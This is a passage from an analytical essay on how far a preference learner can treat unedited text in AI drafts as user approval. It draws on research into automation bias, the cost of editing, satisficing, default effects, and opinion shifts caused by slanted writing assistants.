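The last column applies the formula (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) to a radiologist's agreement with a suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists agreed with 79.7% of the correct suggestions and gave an incorrect rating in 80.2% of the cases with wrong suggestions. If all of those incorrect ratings matched the suggestion, the radiologists agreed with correct and wrong suggestions about equally often, and their agreement would be no evidence that a suggestion was correct. Some incorrect ratings may have differed from the suggestion, so the true factor may be somewhat higher.

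The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one, because it is not measured against radiologists working alone. Sánchez also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

The results apply only partly to editing. The radiologists had to rate every image, so even agreeing with the suggestion meant making a decision about what the researchers were measuring, whereas an editor can send a paragraph without making any decision about it. The radiologists also knew what question to answer, while an editor has to find the fault first. Both differences suggest that editors would miss more. On the other hand, rating a mammogram is difficult even for specialists, while anyone who knows Marta can see that "Martin" is wrong. The experiment is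 evidence that a wrong suggestion can sway people who are examining the right thing, but its percentages are not estimates of *a* for a draft.

Experience helped, and it helped more in another experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI warnings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without it. An expert's decision to leave text alone may therefore deserve more weight when the text is about their own subject. But Biro's physicians were also qualified, and they still missed most of the errors.

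### Trust, fatigue and long sessions

The same user may check drafts carefully one week and hardly at all another, partly because their trust in the drafts changes. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

Checking less as an assistant improves can be perfectly sensible. In Lijo's model, a user weighs the time spent checking against the cost of sending a fault. Below some error rate, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the user checks just enough to bring the share of drafts sent with a fault down to that rate. Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the user fixes every fault they find:

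| Drafts with a fault | Faults the user catches (*a*) | Odds that an untouched draft is sound multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10 |
| 4% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | None | 1 |

As the drafts get better, the user's silence becomes weaker evidence, even though the user is behaving sensibly. Trusting the drafts too much weakens it further. If 20% of drafts have a fault but the user thinks only 4% do, the user catches half of the faults instead of 90%. The user is then only twice as likely to leave a sound draft unedited as a faulty one, rather than 10 times as likely, and 10% of drafts go out with a fault.

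Lijo tested the effect of trust only on AI reviewers. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. The reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing, rather than checking gradually more as errors became more common, so the exact numbers in the table shouldn't be taken too seriously.

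Some evidence suggests that people have the same tendency. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had encountered errors verified more. The survey doesn't show whether clinicians left content unverified out of carelessness or because they sensibly concentrated on risky passages. If they do concentrate on risky passages, *a* is high for a dosage and low for a polite closing line in the same note.

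Fatigue is another reason a user may miss a fault. People make more errors the longer they spend on a task that needs sustained attention, an effect psychologists call "vigilance decrement". *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) identifies the main explanation as resource theory, roughly the idea that attention draws on a limited supply. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift.

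Recent studies of people judging text are mixed:

- In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. Their ability to tell whether AI had written the text stayed at about 56%. The analysis was exploratory and did not account for people dropping out.
- In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), accuracy fell after about 30 items, and participants increasingly chose "fake".
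- *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no fatigue effect. Judges picked the same type of document as human-written in about 46% of pairs at the start, middle and end of a session.
- In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts. Two of them clearly gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which may mean that they had stopped thinking about each one.

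None of these four studies had people edit drafts, so they don't show how quickly *a* falls over an afternoon of email. They suggest that tired people may fall back on a habitual answer. In *Can Humans Tell?* that answer was "fake", but for someone editing a draft the easiest response is to do nothing. If the manager's *a* is 0.5 for the first email of the day and 0.2 for the thirtieth, the factor for an untouched passage drops from 2 to 1.25. The thirtieth email will probably contain more untouched text than the first, but each untouched passage will be weaker evidence of what the manager wants.

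## When a noticed fault is not worth fixing

The project manager may notice that the email to Priya is too stiff and send it anyway. The second factor in *a* is the chance that a user who has noticed a fault does something about it. This chance depends on how much the user minds the fault and on the editing effort, which is the time, attention and typing needed to decide on a change and make it.

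### What an edit costs

To change a sentence, a user has to decide that it needs changing, think of better words, find the place, and type them. Some changes also require information from outside the draft. To check that the budget is "comfortably within our limit", the manager would have to open the budget.

Researchers who study how people correct machine translation often divide effort into three kinds, following Hans Krings (2001). Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, defines technical effort as the physical work with keyboard and mouse, cognitive effort as the thinking, and temporal effort as the time taken. Krings proposed that technical and cognitive effort together produce temporal effort. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, object that thinking time and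 typing time don't simply add up, because people also think while they type. Software can log time and keystrokes, but researchers have to infer thinking from signs such as pauses.

For simple changes, a rough estimate is possible without observing anyone. The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, breaks a routine computer task into small actions and adds up a standard time for each. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, lists the times for an average user. On those figures, changing "Martin" to "Marta" takes about seven seconds:

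| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Decide to correct the name (one routine thought) | 1.2 |
| Remember the right name (one routine thought) | 1.2 |
| Point the mouse at "Martin" | 1.1 |
| Double-click to select it (four button movements at 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Move the hand to the keyboard | 0.4 |
| Type "Marta" (six keystrokes at 0.28, counting Shift) | 1.7 |
| Check the result (one routine thought) | 1.2 |
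| **Total** | **7.2** |

Even here, thinking takes up half the time.

By the same method, moving a paragraph with cut and paste takes about ten seconds. Changing the tone takes much longer. Replacing 60 words would take the manager about 360 keystrokes, including spaces, or 101 seconds of typing. An expert typist, at 0.12 seconds per keystroke, would need 43 seconds, and someone unfamiliar with the keyboard, at 1.2 seconds, would need more than seven minutes. Unedited formal wording is therefore weaker evidence of approval from a slow typist than from a fast one. The same is probably true of people who edit on a phone.

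Kieras warns that the 1.2 seconds covers only routine thinking, such as remembering a file name, and not problem-solving or creative thought. The estimate is reasonable for the name but too low for the other two faults. To move the paragraph, the manager has to work out which order would be better, and may then have to repair sentences that refer back to something that now comes later. Changing the tone means composing new sentences, and thinking of them can easily take longer than typing them.

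### Weighing the gain against the cost

The simplest account of whether a user fixes a noticed fault is a threshold rule. Let *g* be the gain from fixing it, measured as the most time the user would give up to be rid of the fault, and let *c* be the time the fix would take. The user edits when *g* is greater than *c*.

Under this rule, an edit shows that the improvement was worth the effort, and leaving a noticed fault alone shows only that fixing it wasn't. A user who leaves a fault that would take seven seconds to fix minds it very little, but a user who leaves one that would take two minutes may mind it a good deal.

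Real users are less consistent. They misjudge how long a change will take, and they care more on some days than others. A common way to allow for this is to make editing more likely as the gain rises above the cost:

P(edit) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*g* − *c*)/*t*))

Here exp is the exponential function and *t* measures how erratic the user is. When the gain from an edit equals the effort it takes, the chance of an edit is 50%. As *t* approaches zero, the formula approaches the strict threshold rule.

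The email example uses *t* = 2 and invented gains. It measures effort in units of about seven seconds, so correcting the name takes 1 unit. Fixing the paragraph order takes 8 units, or just under a minute, mostly to work out a better order and repair the transitions. Fixing the tone takes 15 units, or about 105 seconds, which allows for little more than the typing.

| Fault | Gain *g* | Cost *c* | Chance of a fix once noticed | If noticed and left alone, odds of approval multiply by |
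|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 10 | 1 | 99% | 91 |
| Stiff greeting | 2 | 1 | 62% | 2.6 |
| Paragraph order | 6 | 8 | 27% | 1.4 |
| Formal tone | 7 | 15 | 2% | 1.02 |

The last column uses the earlier factor 1/(1 − *a*), for a user who is certain to notice any fault.

The manager minds the tone more than three times as much as the greeting, but fixes the greeting about 35 times as often. Over a hundred emails with the same faults, a manager who noticed them all would correct the greeting about 62 times, the order 27 times and the tone twice. A learner that ranked these three preferences by how often the manager acted on them would reverse their true ranking. Edits mostly reflect dislikes of faults that are easy to fix, and even a strong dislike rarely leads to an edit when the fault takes a lot of work to fix.

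For the order and the tone, these chances are well below the rough figures in the first section. If the chances of noticing stay the same, *a* falls from 0.16 for both to about 0.05 for the order and 0.01 for the tone.

The learner can infer more from unedited text when editing takes less effort. If a button that makes the email friendlier cut the effort of fixing the tone from 15 to 1, the chance of a fix would rise from 2% to 95%, and leaving the tone alone would then be strong evidence that the manager approved of it. A deadline makes unedited text weaker evidence. If every minute is worth twice as much, so that the effort of each fix counts double, the manager still fixes the name 98% of the time, but the chance of fixing the paragraph order drops from 27% to below 1%.

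Designers can also make accepting text take effort, by requiring people to give a reason for keeping it as well as for rejecting it. In the experiment *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided which of eight AI suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed, to adopt for their own proposals. Some of the students had to justify their decisions in writing.

The formula applies only to faults the user has noticed. For text with nothing wrong, where the gain is zero, it still gives a 38% chance of an edit when the edit takes an effort of 1, which is far too high. It also treats each fault separately, although users can often fix several together. For example, a manager who is correcting "Martin" already has the cursor near the greeting. Rewriting the whole email would fix both the order and the tone, for a combined gain of 13. If that took an effort of 16, the manager would do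 it 18% of the time, compared with 2% for fixing the tone alone.

### Stopping at good enough

The threshold rule assumes that the user weighs each fault. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, which he called satisficing. A manager who satisfices sends the email once it seems good enough, without weighing each fault.

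This makes untouched text harder to interpret, because a satisficing user also leaves faults that would be easy to fix. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the ophthalmologist who left in the advice to wait one week before washing one's hair could have changed "1 week" to "2 weeks" in a few seconds. Under the threshold rule, that doctor hardly cared about the difference. But it is at least as likely that the doctor was checking only whether the draft was "not completely wrong" and left it alone because it met that standard.

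The two accounts also differ on what happens when editing gets easier. A user who weighs the effort of a fix against its benefit will make more changes. A satisficing user who already finds the draft good enough won't, and may not read closely enough to find the remaining faults. A higher standard would help, and the user might apply one to a letter to an important client but not to a note to Priya.

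In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to measure whether a writer would accept an AI suggestion. Citing Simon's work, they treat acceptance as a series of checks. The suggestion must first be usable at all, for instance grammatical, and then fit the writer's style and meaning. It is rejected at the first check it fails. They compared language models' verdicts with those of experts on about 1,200 suggestions. GPT-5.1 matched the experts 81% of the time when it used the full series of checks and 78% when it made a single overall judgement. The advantage was larger with two other models, at 69% against 49% and 82% against 64%.

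This is only weak evidence about how people decide. The experts worked through a checklist, which favours a model that does the same. Agreement corrected for chance was also low, at 0.25 or less, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would achieve. But if people do accept suggestions this way, an accepted suggestion had no fault serious enough for the writer to reject it, and the writer may never have compared it with anything better.

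### Why some changes are cheaper than others

Deleting text usually takes less time than adding it. Kieras's figures imply that selecting a fifteen-word sentence and pressing Delete takes between five and six seconds, including time to think before and after. Adding a sentence of the same length has the same edit distance, 15 words, but takes about 29 seconds, nearly all of it typing and not counting the time to decide what to write.

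People do delete more than they add. When the doctors in the study by Sharma and colleagues edited AI drafts by hand, they made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions. The edited drafts shrank from an average of 356 characters to 264. In a study described in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people answering emails on a phone with AI suggestions removed text 25 times and added information 11 times while working on the first screen.

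Effort is only part of the explanation. The doctors also had good reason to cut the AI answers, which they thought were too long for patients. A preference learner can't determine how much of the imbalance comes from a preference for short text and how much from the effort of writing. If it attributes the whole imbalance to that preference, its drafts could become steadily shorter, and users who notice something missing would often not bother to add it.

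Local changes also take less effort than changes that affect a whole text. Lacruz and colleagues reproduce Irina Temnikova's ranking of ten kinds of translation error, ordered by how hard they should be to correct. The right word in the wrong form is easiest, and phrases in the wrong order are hardest. A missing word ranks as slightly harder than an extra one. The ranking began as an assumption, but according to Nunes Vieira, a 2012 study by Koponen and others found that errors spanning longer stretches of text did take more editing time per word.

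In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors correcting thousands of sentences of ordinary English, some of which grammar software had already been through. Rewriting and punctuation changes most affected how long a sentence took. In the doctors' study, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections across both editing conditions, but only nine cases of rewording or restructuring.

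People will still make a laborious change if the fault bothers them enough. In the phone study, the most common edit on the second screen was reordering or merging sentences and paragraphs, which participants did 35 times. They had accepted about nine suggestions per email, and an email assembled from that many pieces probably needs reordering more often than one written in one go. Even so, participants wrote 30% of the emails entirely from suggestions and made no changes afterwards.

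Even a one-word correction can take a lot of effort if the editor has to look something up. Lacruz and colleagues distinguish errors that an editor can fix on sight, such as "he drink the coffee", from errors that require going back to the original text. In their example, an editor who reads "Helen Monica helps" cannot know who is helping whom without checking the original. Five translation students corrected machine translations while software recorded their pauses. Errors that required the original predicted pauses per word better than errors that did not. Similarly, changing the email's claim about the budget limit would take seconds, but finding out whether it needs changing could take much longer.

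Style faults can take less effort to fix than factual ones. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar et al., 2025) studied professional translators correcting medical abstracts and social media posts. It suggests that medical texts may take longer because translators have to check terminology, while style errors in social media posts often have simple fixes. An informal word in a post can be fixed on its own, but the email's tone takes more work to fix because it runs through every sentence.

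Editing effort also differs between people. Sarti and colleagues found that the choice to leave machine output unedited was "highly subjective". Their model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for the editor and the passage, and 41% when it did not. The average effort for each type of change would therefore be a poor guide to any one user's effort. A learner would do better to estimate it from that user's history, such as how fast they type and which kinds of change they have made before.

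### Measuring effort from the text

A learner usually has only the two versions of the text from which to estimate how much effort an edit took. Researchers still use edit distance to judge new writing assistants. *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (2026) reports savings in edit distance and keystrokes as a reduction in human editing effort.

Devatine and Abraham proposed a measure that handles moved and copied text better. It is based on file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated stretch of text with a pointer to the earlier copy. The method splits the draft into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already occurred, and counts them. It then appends the final version to the draft and counts how many phrases this adds. If a user swaps two paragraphs, each is one long stretch that already occurs in the draft, so the swap adds only a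 few phrases.

On their accounting answers, this compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.71, only slightly above the 0.68 for edit distance. With the reference material included, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.59 for edit distance. A correlation of 0.81 accounts for about two thirds of the variation in editing time.

The advantage seems to depend on people moving or pasting blocks of text. Devatine and Abraham also analysed machine translations that five professionals had corrected in software without block operations, and the two measures did about equally well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.73 depending on the translator. Fang and colleagues likewise found almost no difference on logs of people revising AI suggestions, where compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.58 and edit distance at 0.59. Their own measure gives more weight to factual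 corrections and changes of meaning than to surface changes. Its correlation was 0.69, which still leaves more than half of the variation in editing time unexplained.

For the five translators, both measures correlated much more strongly with keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91) than with time, so they are good estimates of technical effort. Much of what they leave out is probably thinking, including deciding whether to change anything. Vadehra and colleagues found that this decision contributed significantly to editing time. Their best model used the number and type of edits and the length of the sentence. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with actual time, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

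The problem may get worse as drafts improve. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), novices edited AI-written audio descriptions, the spoken commentary that tells blind viewers what is on screen. They kept 93% of the text in the better drafts and 67% in the weaker ones. The human-written share of the text correlated with the time taken at 0.71 across all drafts, but at only 0.40 for the better drafts. When there is little to change, novices presumably spend most of their time reading and checking.

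Lacruz and colleagues give an example of effort that doesn't appear in the final text. An editor begins to change a sentence, then restores the original, so the edit distance is zero. The abandoned attempt suggests that the user noticed something and wanted to change it, but either found the change too much trouble or decided that the original was better. A keystroke log would at least show that the user had considered the passage.

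### Effort that is not time

Measuring effort in seconds makes the threshold rule easy to work with, but people don't always prefer the fastest way of working. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text with a mobile keyboard that showed word suggestions always, never, or only when a suggestion was likely enough to be useful. When the keyboard showed more suggestions, people pressed fewer keys and liked it better, but they took longer on average because they had to look at the suggestions and decide whether to use them. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that people typing on a phone already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text.

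Longer AI suggestions also take time and effort to evaluate. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote short essays with or without an assistant that offered text when they paused. Those with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 24 seconds, or 10%, sooner. They spent 109 to 112 seconds with a suggestion on the screen. They would have spent some of that time thinking anyway, since suggestions appeared only after about two seconds without typing, but the researchers conclude that weighing the suggestions took substantial time and effort.

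*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) also found only modest time savings in an experiment that rewarded writers for either originality or technical quality. The likely reasons, according to the researchers, are that the rewards made people rely on the AI less and that reading, judging and revising its output takes effort. Under the threshold rule, a reward for good writing raises *g*, so people should leave fewer noticed faults unfixed. The comparison of writing times does not test this directly.

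The study by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when editing becomes easier, and its results suggest that time is the wrong measure of effort. Doctors spent an average of 85 seconds on each answer they edited by instructing the AI, compared with 50 seconds on each one they edited by hand, and some answers needed as many as seven rounds of instructions. Yet they rated giving instructions as less demanding, both mentally and physically, and changed more of the drafts that way.

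The study was small, so the difference could be due to chance, and answers that took several rounds may have been the harder ones. But if the pattern is real, *c* in the threshold rule should stand for how burdensome a change feels. A learner that estimated *c* from editing times would have predicted fewer changes by instruction, but the doctors made more.

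## How the draft changes what the user accepts

Users who miss or tolerate a fault would still prefer the passage changed. But a user can also like a passage partly because it was already there. The project manager would have opened the email with Thursday's meeting if writing alone, but may come to prefer the draft's order after reading it.

The formula with *a* counts this as approval. Whether a preference learner should too depends on how much of the approval the draft itself caused and on what the learner is meant to predict.

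### Why people keep what is already there

The default effect is the tendency to keep whichever option is already in place. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets out three explanations for it.

- **Ease:** keeping the default takes no action and saves the trouble of working out what one wants.
- **Implied recommendation:** people take the default as advice from whoever chose it.
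- **Reference point:** people treat the default as something they already have, so switching feels like giving it up.

Researchers often call the second explanation "implied endorsement", or just "endorsement". They mean that a default seems like a recommendation, not that the user approves of it. For example, a manager who dislikes a stiff greeting can still see it as recommended because it is in the draft.

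Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their renovated home. Some were told the bulbs were incandescent, and others that they were efficient fluorescent ones, which cost $54 instead of $9. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were.

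People were assigned their starting bulbs at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes. About 20% of people wanted incandescent bulbs enough to ask for them, and another 24% would keep them if already installed but not ask for them. If nobody switched to be contrary, 46% of those who kept the incandescent bulbs would have asked for them had the other kind been installed.

Many of the others probably saw reasons to prefer the installed bulb. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing, and they tended to think of more points in favour of the installed bulb, and sooner. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, the idea that people look for reasons for one option first and that those reasons then make it harder to recall reasons for the other. Saying they had chosen the easier option, or the one the contractor seemed to want, did not predict whether participants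 kept the default. In a second experiment, people who decided quickly were no more likely to keep it than people who decided slowly.

A third experiment controlled the order of people's thoughts. When participants had to begin with reasons favouring the installed bulb, their choices differed by 39 percentage points depending on which bulb that was. When they had to begin with reasons favouring the other bulb, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order of thoughts eliminates the default effect. But in the second comparison the order of thoughts worked against the default, so the two influences may have cancelled out. If the order of thoughts were the whole explanation, people should have been more likely to choose a bulb when it was not installed. The experiment, with 126 people in four groups, was too small to show whether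 it is.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where people chose between two options. The effect varied widely and was clearly positive in 46 datasets, uncertain in ten and negative in two. It tended to be larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. The researchers speculate that this is because people hold their consumer preferences less strongly.

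To compare the three explanations, two coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each one. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry a recommendation or to be the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference. That doesn't contradict the role of editing effort in drafts, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Outside the laboratory, the difference in effort can be large. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarized statement.

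All three explanations plausibly apply to a draft. Accepting it is easy because it avoids the editing effort already described. A draft can also seem like a recommendation, since a manager who is unsure how to order an email may assume that the assistant knows the usual way. Finally, the draft is the reference point because the manager reads its version first. The manager therefore thinks of reasons why the background might help Priya before reasons for opening with the meeting, which may not come to mind at all.

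The 27 points don't apply to untouched passages, though. Someone choosing a light bulb faces one question with both answers given, while a draft contains hundreds of small choices and the user has to think of the alternatives. That should make the default effect stronger for choices like paragraph order, where the manager may have no alternative in mind. The effect should be close to zero for "Martin", because the manager knows that Marta's name is Marta.

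### Four reasons for accepting a suggestion

*Reactive Writers* describes how this happens while people write. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media's effect on society, with an assistant that offered text whenever they paused. They had instructed the assistant to be either positive or critical about social media. Right after each session, they replayed it to the participant and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

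The most common of the four main reasons participants gave for accepting suggestions was that they agreed with the content, although their standard for agreement was often low. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others admired the writing. One participant thought it sounded like the work of somebody who had researched the topic and began to believe it for that reason, inferring a recommendation from polish alone. Another reason was that judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one.

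Finally, some participants treated a suggestion as a starting point they could change later. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one said. Someone who accepts text this way has postponed deciding whether to keep it, and may never return to it.

Being able to edit made participants feel in control. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always take the text back. Another denied being influenced at all, citing the suggestions they had turned down. On Simmons's account, easy editing is part of what makes silence good evidence of consent, but for these writers it was also a reason to accept text with less thought. Two said that after a few good suggestions they began pressing Tab without reading the whole sentence.

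The researchers couldn't tell from nineteen interviews how common any of this is, so they also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from a similar experiment, which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The more suggestions people saw about a topic, the more they wrote about it, even after allowing for text they had copied from the assistant. That correlation is partly circular, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

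The assistant's suggestions also influenced text that people had edited. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept the assistant's framing. Another said that such editing produced the same ideas in different words. Similarly, a manager who rewrites every sentence of the background in a friendlier tone may still leave it at the top of the email, where the draft put it. A learner that uses only the rewritten sentences may treat the heavy editing as evidence that the manager carefully reviewed the whole draft.

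Two features of the study limit what it shows about drafts. The researchers made the assistant opinionated so that its influence would be easier to see. Also, writers had to press a key to accept a suggestion, whereas a user can leave a paragraph in a finished draft without doing anything. This difference suggests that accepting a draft may involve even less thought than these writers described.

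### Sounding like oneself

People can also accept edited text as their own when it still resembles the AI's writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied writing in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each participant wrote two texts alone and edited four AI drafts based on details the participant had supplied. The researchers told participants to make the drafts sound like themselves and to spend at least two minutes on each.

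The researchers measured style with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style and away from the AI's, but the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same participant had written alone. They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to that participant's unaided writing.

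The participants didn't seem to notice this gap. On average, they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24).

One participant changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" in an AI draft of wedding vows and made a few other small edits. By the researchers' measure, the edited vows were no closer to the participant's own writing than the draft was. A learner that treated the unedited text as a sample of this person's style would mostly learn the model's style.

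The participants' judgement may still be right. They may have missed some of the AI's habits, or noticed them and not cared. One participant cut a draft's flowery praise down to "an amazing man", but another added "She will forever be a part of our lives". A cliché that somebody leaves alone could be one they like. The measure is also imperfect. When the researchers tested whether it could pick out a participant's second text from 81 candidates, it ranked the right one first 45% of the time. Some of the gap may also come from the topics, since people edited and wrote on different ones.

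The study shows that someone can edit a text for style, approve of the result, and still leave in a good deal that they would not have written. It doesn't establish that the drafts changed people's idea of their own style, since nobody recorded that idea beforehand.

For such writing in future, 58 of the study's 81 participants preferred editing AI drafts, 20 preferred writing alone and three would use the drafts as they were. Those who preferred writing alone cared more about originality and less about efficiency than those who preferred editing, but both groups gave similar weight to style and the work of correcting it. Effort may therefore not be the main reason people avoid AI drafts. This finding is exploratory and concerns the decision to use a draft at all. Someone who has chosen to use one may still leave a sentence unchanged because of the effort of editing it.

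The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded those who didn't finish or who never edited any draft. The results therefore describe only people who were willing to edit, and leave out the people whose lack of edits is hardest to interpret.

### When people know that an AI wrote the draft

If a draft carries an implied recommendation, its influence should depend on who seems to have written it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, the experiment on editing scientific abstracts, tested part of this. Its 297 participants edited either published abstracts or AI-written versions, and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited abstract. The researchers told about half of each group where the text had come from.

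| Text to edit | Average edit distance, source not stated | Average edit distance, source stated |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract by people | 310 characters | 248 characters |
| AI-written abstract | 245 characters | 210 characters |

Learning that people had written an abstract reduced editing by a fifth, a difference unlikely to be chance. Learning that an AI had written it also went with less editing, but that difference could well be chance, and there was no sign of extra scrutiny. By contrast, in *Human or machine?*, a study of people correcting translations, 93% of the 60 participants said they check a text more carefully when they believe an AI produced it. The people editing abstracts were a different group, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an "AI draft" label makes untouched text more trustworthy evidence of endorsement.

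The result for the published abstracts is more revealing. Participants left more of the text alone when they knew that people had written it, although the text was the same in both conditions. They may have deferred to the authors, which would make their lack of edits poor evidence about the text. Or they may have sensibly reasoned that a researcher's wording probably had a purpose. Either way, a learner trained only on the edits would predict that one group liked the abstracts better, when the groups differed only in what they had been told about who wrote them.

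Knowing the source also affected which changes people made. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used this experiment's keystroke records to sort the edits by type. When participants with at least a master's degree knew that an AI had written the abstract, restructuring fell by 16 percentage points as a share of their edits, while replacing one stretch of text with another rose by 19 points. The pattern reversed when participants learned that people had written the abstract.

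The researchers attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Another possibility is that people looked for wording that sounded like an AI and paid less attention to the structure. If editors of AI drafts generally do this, paragraph order will often survive for reasons that have little to do with its merits. In this experiment, the structure of the original did tend to survive. Even after editing, the AI-written abstracts had clearer sentences than the published ones but held together less well as a whole.

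### When the user's opinions change

A draft can influence what people believe after they have finished writing, as well as what they accept in the text. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. Independent judges found that posts written with this assistant leaned towards its side. The writers' answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

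Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about issues such as standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one position. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants were unaware of the shift.

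The assistant's suggestions changed people's attitudes more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text, so reading the arguments does not fully explain the change. Attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to a report quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not significantly reduce the shift.

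Most users will not know that a draft has changed their view, so asking them afterwards whether they stand by a passage will not reveal the draft's influence. A useful comparison needs a record of what the user thought before seeing the draft.

The experiments surveyed people right after the task, so they don't show how long the shift lasts. They also used deliberately slanted suggestions on political questions, while most drafts are about budgets and meetings. However, a manager is unlikely to have deep convictions about paragraph order, and a weakly held preference may be easier to change than an opinion on the death penalty.

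### Approval before and after reading

There is a good case that approval formed after reading a draft is still approval. The manager considered the paragraph order, liked it, and could have changed it in about a minute, which is enough for endorsement. The preference doesn't have to be older than the text, and often there is no older preference. One participant in *Reactive Writers* agreed with suggestions about points that had not come to mind while writing. People also change their minds for good reasons. If a colleague had recommended putting the background first and the manager had come to agree, nobody would insist that the manager's real preference was the old one.

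Discounting such approval can also be condescending. Baumler and colleagues consider tools that would point out leftover AI style to writers, but worry that these might intrude on people's autonomy by prescribing what it means to sound like themselves.

The manager might have approved just as sincerely of the opposite order if the draft had used it. The people who kept their light bulbs could give reasons, but many would have found reasons to keep the other kind if the contractor had installed those. When a user would have approved either version, their approval is real, but it isn't evidence of which version they wanted beforehand.

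The formula can be extended to separate the two questions. Let *s* be the chance that reading the draft changes the mind of a user who would otherwise have wanted the passage different. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a rough idea of how large such a number can be. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. These were quick judgements of ambiguous pictures, so the figure may not carry over to writing. On the other hand, the participants had already committed to an answer, unlike someone who starts from a draft.

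Suppose again that there are 1,000 passages, and that the user would originally have wanted 300 of them to be different. If *s* is one third, the user comes to accept the draft's version of 100 of those. The user still wants the other 200 changed and, if *a* is 0.5, corrects 100 of them. Of the 900 passages left untouched, the user now disapproves of 100 (11%) but would originally have wanted 200 (22%) to be different.

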